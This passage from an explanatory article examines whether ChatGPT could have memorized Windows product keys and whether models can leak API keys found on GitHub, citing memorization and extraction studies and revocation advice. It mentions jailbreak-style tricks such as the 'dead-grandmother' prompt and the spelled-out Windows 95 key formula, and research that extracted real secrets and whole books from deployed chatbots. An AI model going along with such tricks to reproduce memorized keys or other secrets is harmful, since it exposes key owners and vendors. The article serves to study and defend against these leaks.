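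It is hard to say how many copies of a key GPT-4o would have needed to memorize it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data into which they had inserted chosen texts a set number of times. Larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions, but a model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) memorized the same texts less well than one trained on 100 billion. GPT-4o is presumably larger than any of these models, which would lower the number of copies needed, but its training set is presumably larger too, which would raise it. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten them by the end.

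### Could ChatGPT have guessed a key?

With 24 possible characters in each of 25 places, there are 24²⁵, or about 3 × 10³⁴, possible strings. If 1,000 keys are public, a random string has about a 3 × 10⁻³² chance of matching one of them. Even if keys used only ten different characters, the chance would be 10⁻²². A trillion random attempts using all 24 characters would have only a 3 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing a match.

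A confirmed match between ChatGPT's output and a published key would rule out luck. A working key is weaker evidence of memorization, at least for old versions of Windows. In 2023, a YouTuber known as Enderman got ChatGPT to produce new Windows 95 keys by describing the known formula for them in words, according to Tom's Hardware's *YouTuber Tricks ChatGPT Into Generating Windows 95 Keys*. About 1 in 30 of those keys worked.

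Most of the Windows 95 keys failed because ChatGPT was bad at arithmetic. Part of each key had to pass a test of divisibility by seven, and ChatGPT seemed to fill that part with random digits. Random digits would pass about one time in seven, so ChatGPT probably made other mistakes too. Some keys still worked, and ChatGPT didn't need to have memorized them. Digital Trends' *Someone just used ChatGPT to generate free Windows keys* pointed out that Windows 95 had a simpler check than later versions, so the same wouldn't be true of Windows 10 keys.

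The guessing-game key was redacted, so readers can't check whether it matches a published one. The keys from the dead-grandmother trick are better evidence, since Laptop Mag traced most, if not all, of them to Microsoft's website. Digital Trends reported that the same trick got genuine Windows 10 keys from Google's chatbot Bard. One would expect this if OpenAI and Google had both trained their models on the many web pages that list generic keys.

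Another explanation for a match is that ChatGPT looked the key up. It could search the web by 2024, and a key copied from a search result would not show that its weights contained the key. The arithmetic can't rule this out, since a search would also produce an exact match. Figueroa does not mention in the post whether search was switched off. A search seems unlikely, though, because ChatGPT normally shows links to the pages it has used, and neither the post nor the coverage mentions any.

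### What would count as proof?

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) requires more evidence of memorization than a model reproducing something from its training data, because a capable model can also complete text it has never seen. In the paper's extreme example, a user pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model does this equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data, so its success shows nothing about memorization.

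They call for a matched comparison, in which researchers run the same procedure on texts that the model trained on and on similar texts that it could not have seen. The results on the unseen texts show how often the model succeeds just because text is predictable. To support a claim of memorization, the model's success rate on the training texts has to be higher than that.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

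| Length of the continuation | Passages from the training data | Baseline from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the short continuations, the baseline was about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. Anyone who tested only the training passages would have mistaken that share for memorization. With 50-token continuations, this error nearly disappeared. The baseline at that length came from a single passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

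Even a few confirmed matches would be strong evidence that ChatGPT had memorized Windows keys, although the table lists short matches as unreliable. Ten tokens of an encyclopedia article are often easy to predict from grammar and general knowledge. Neither helps to predict a key's 25 apparently random characters, so the baseline for keys should be close to zero.

The best keys for such a comparison would be ones that first appeared online after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. A web search could find both old and new keys, but the model could have memorized only the old ones. A researcher would need a fair number of new keys, because with N unseen examples the method can't be used to certify a false-positive rate below 1 in N + 1. With 99 new keys, the lowest rate would be 1%.

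Cooper and colleagues add the practical requirement that someone could extract the text in a realistic number of attempts. By their measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages were so unlikely to be generated that extracting them would take longer than the age of the universe.

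The guessing game would probably pass this practical test, since Figueroa described getting the key in one short conversation, with an occasional restart. But his post doesn't compare the results with unseen keys, identify a published match or say whether ChatGPT used search. Memorization is still the most likely explanation if the keys were generic, because they appear on so many pages. Showing that the supposed Wells Fargo key was a memorized secret would require a match with a page from before the cutoff and evidence that the bank owned the key.

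### Could a model reveal a leaked API key?

Figueroa's broader warning was about API keys uploaded to GitHub by mistake. Such a key can do harm through a model only if it reaches the training data, the model memorizes it, and a user extracts it while it still works.

Exposed keys are common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) put the 2021 figure at 11 million. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the increase is large. GitGuardian also found that commits written with AI assistants were twice as likely to leak a secret.

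People paste keys into chatbots too. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 different real API keys in a dataset of users' coding conversations. The researchers withheld the list because some keys were still in use. A company that trained a model on such conversations without removing the keys would include them in the training data.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce text they have memorized. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, and they did not have to jailbreak Gemini or Grok. They recovered only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so the low figure may reflect its guardrails more than how much it had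 memorized.

Harry Potter is an unusually favorable case because so many copies and quotations of it exist. The experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most recovered 10% of the text or less. The results make it quite believable that GPT-4o could recite a generic Windows key, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could recite a password that one programmer uploaded once.

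In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to extract API keys from language models. In most of their experiments, they first trained three open models on their own keys, 100 from each of five services. Their best results for the three models averaged 35, 35 and 49 keys out of each 100. The results varied more by service than by model. The researchers recovered 56 to 65 of the Google keys but only 6 to 17 of the OpenAI keys.

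These experiments show that a model can store an API key and reproduce it for someone who sees only its output. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because the training was designed to plant the keys. Most of the convincing-looking keys were made up. On average, fewer than a quarter were real for any of the services, and only about 2% of the OpenAI keys were real. Makhlouf and colleagues saw similar results with email addresses. In one setup, a model wrote about 1,632 different addresses per run, of which only 27 were in the Enron data.

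Zhao, Jiang and colleagues also tested three deployed systems that they had not trained: Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They present six keys that these systems produced, five for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's service and one for Google's, with the middle characters hidden. They searched GitHub and found a public match for each key. Of the work discussed here, this comes closest to confirming Figueroa's warning. It is better evidence than the guessing game because the researchers checked for matches and reported the result.

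For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test whether the keys worked, so some could be expired keys or sample strings from a tutorial. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of public copies of each key. That number would show whether the models had memorized a one-off leak or something programmers had pasted into hundreds of projects. The paper also includes no comparison with keys the systems could not have seen, and it doesn't discuss web search.

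Figueroa's warning is therefore reasonable, but the guessing game does little to support it because it probably drew on widely copied keys. The risk from any one upload is probably small, but with more than 28 million new leaks in a year, even a small rate could let people obtain many working keys.

### Why deleting a leaked key isn't enough

Deleting a key from a file on GitHub usually leaves it in the project's history, because Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, keeps earlier versions. Other people may also have copied the project, and a crawler may have saved the page for a training set. If a model has already memorized the key, deleting the original does not change the model's weights.

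The owner can't easily find out whether this has happened. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a text is not evidence that the model never saw it. Statistical tests are not much better. Noor and colleagues tested three measures that detect whether a secret was in the training data, to see how well each predicted which secrets the model would reveal. The best scored 0.69 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

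Developers can reduce the risk by removing secrets from the training data or by changing how they train the model. Noor and colleagues tested a training method that limits the influence of each example and adds random noise. They extracted no secrets from models trained this way, even when a secret had appeared 50 times. But the Llama model's accuracy on a standard language test fell to 47%, compared with 81% when they used the limits without the noise.

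Revoking the key avoids all of this. The service that issued it stops accepting it, so every copy becomes useless, including any in a model's weights. Microsoft did much the same when it blocked the leaked Windows XP key. But the owner then needs a new key, which can mean updating every program that used the old one, and many owners apparently never revoke their leaked keys. GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026.
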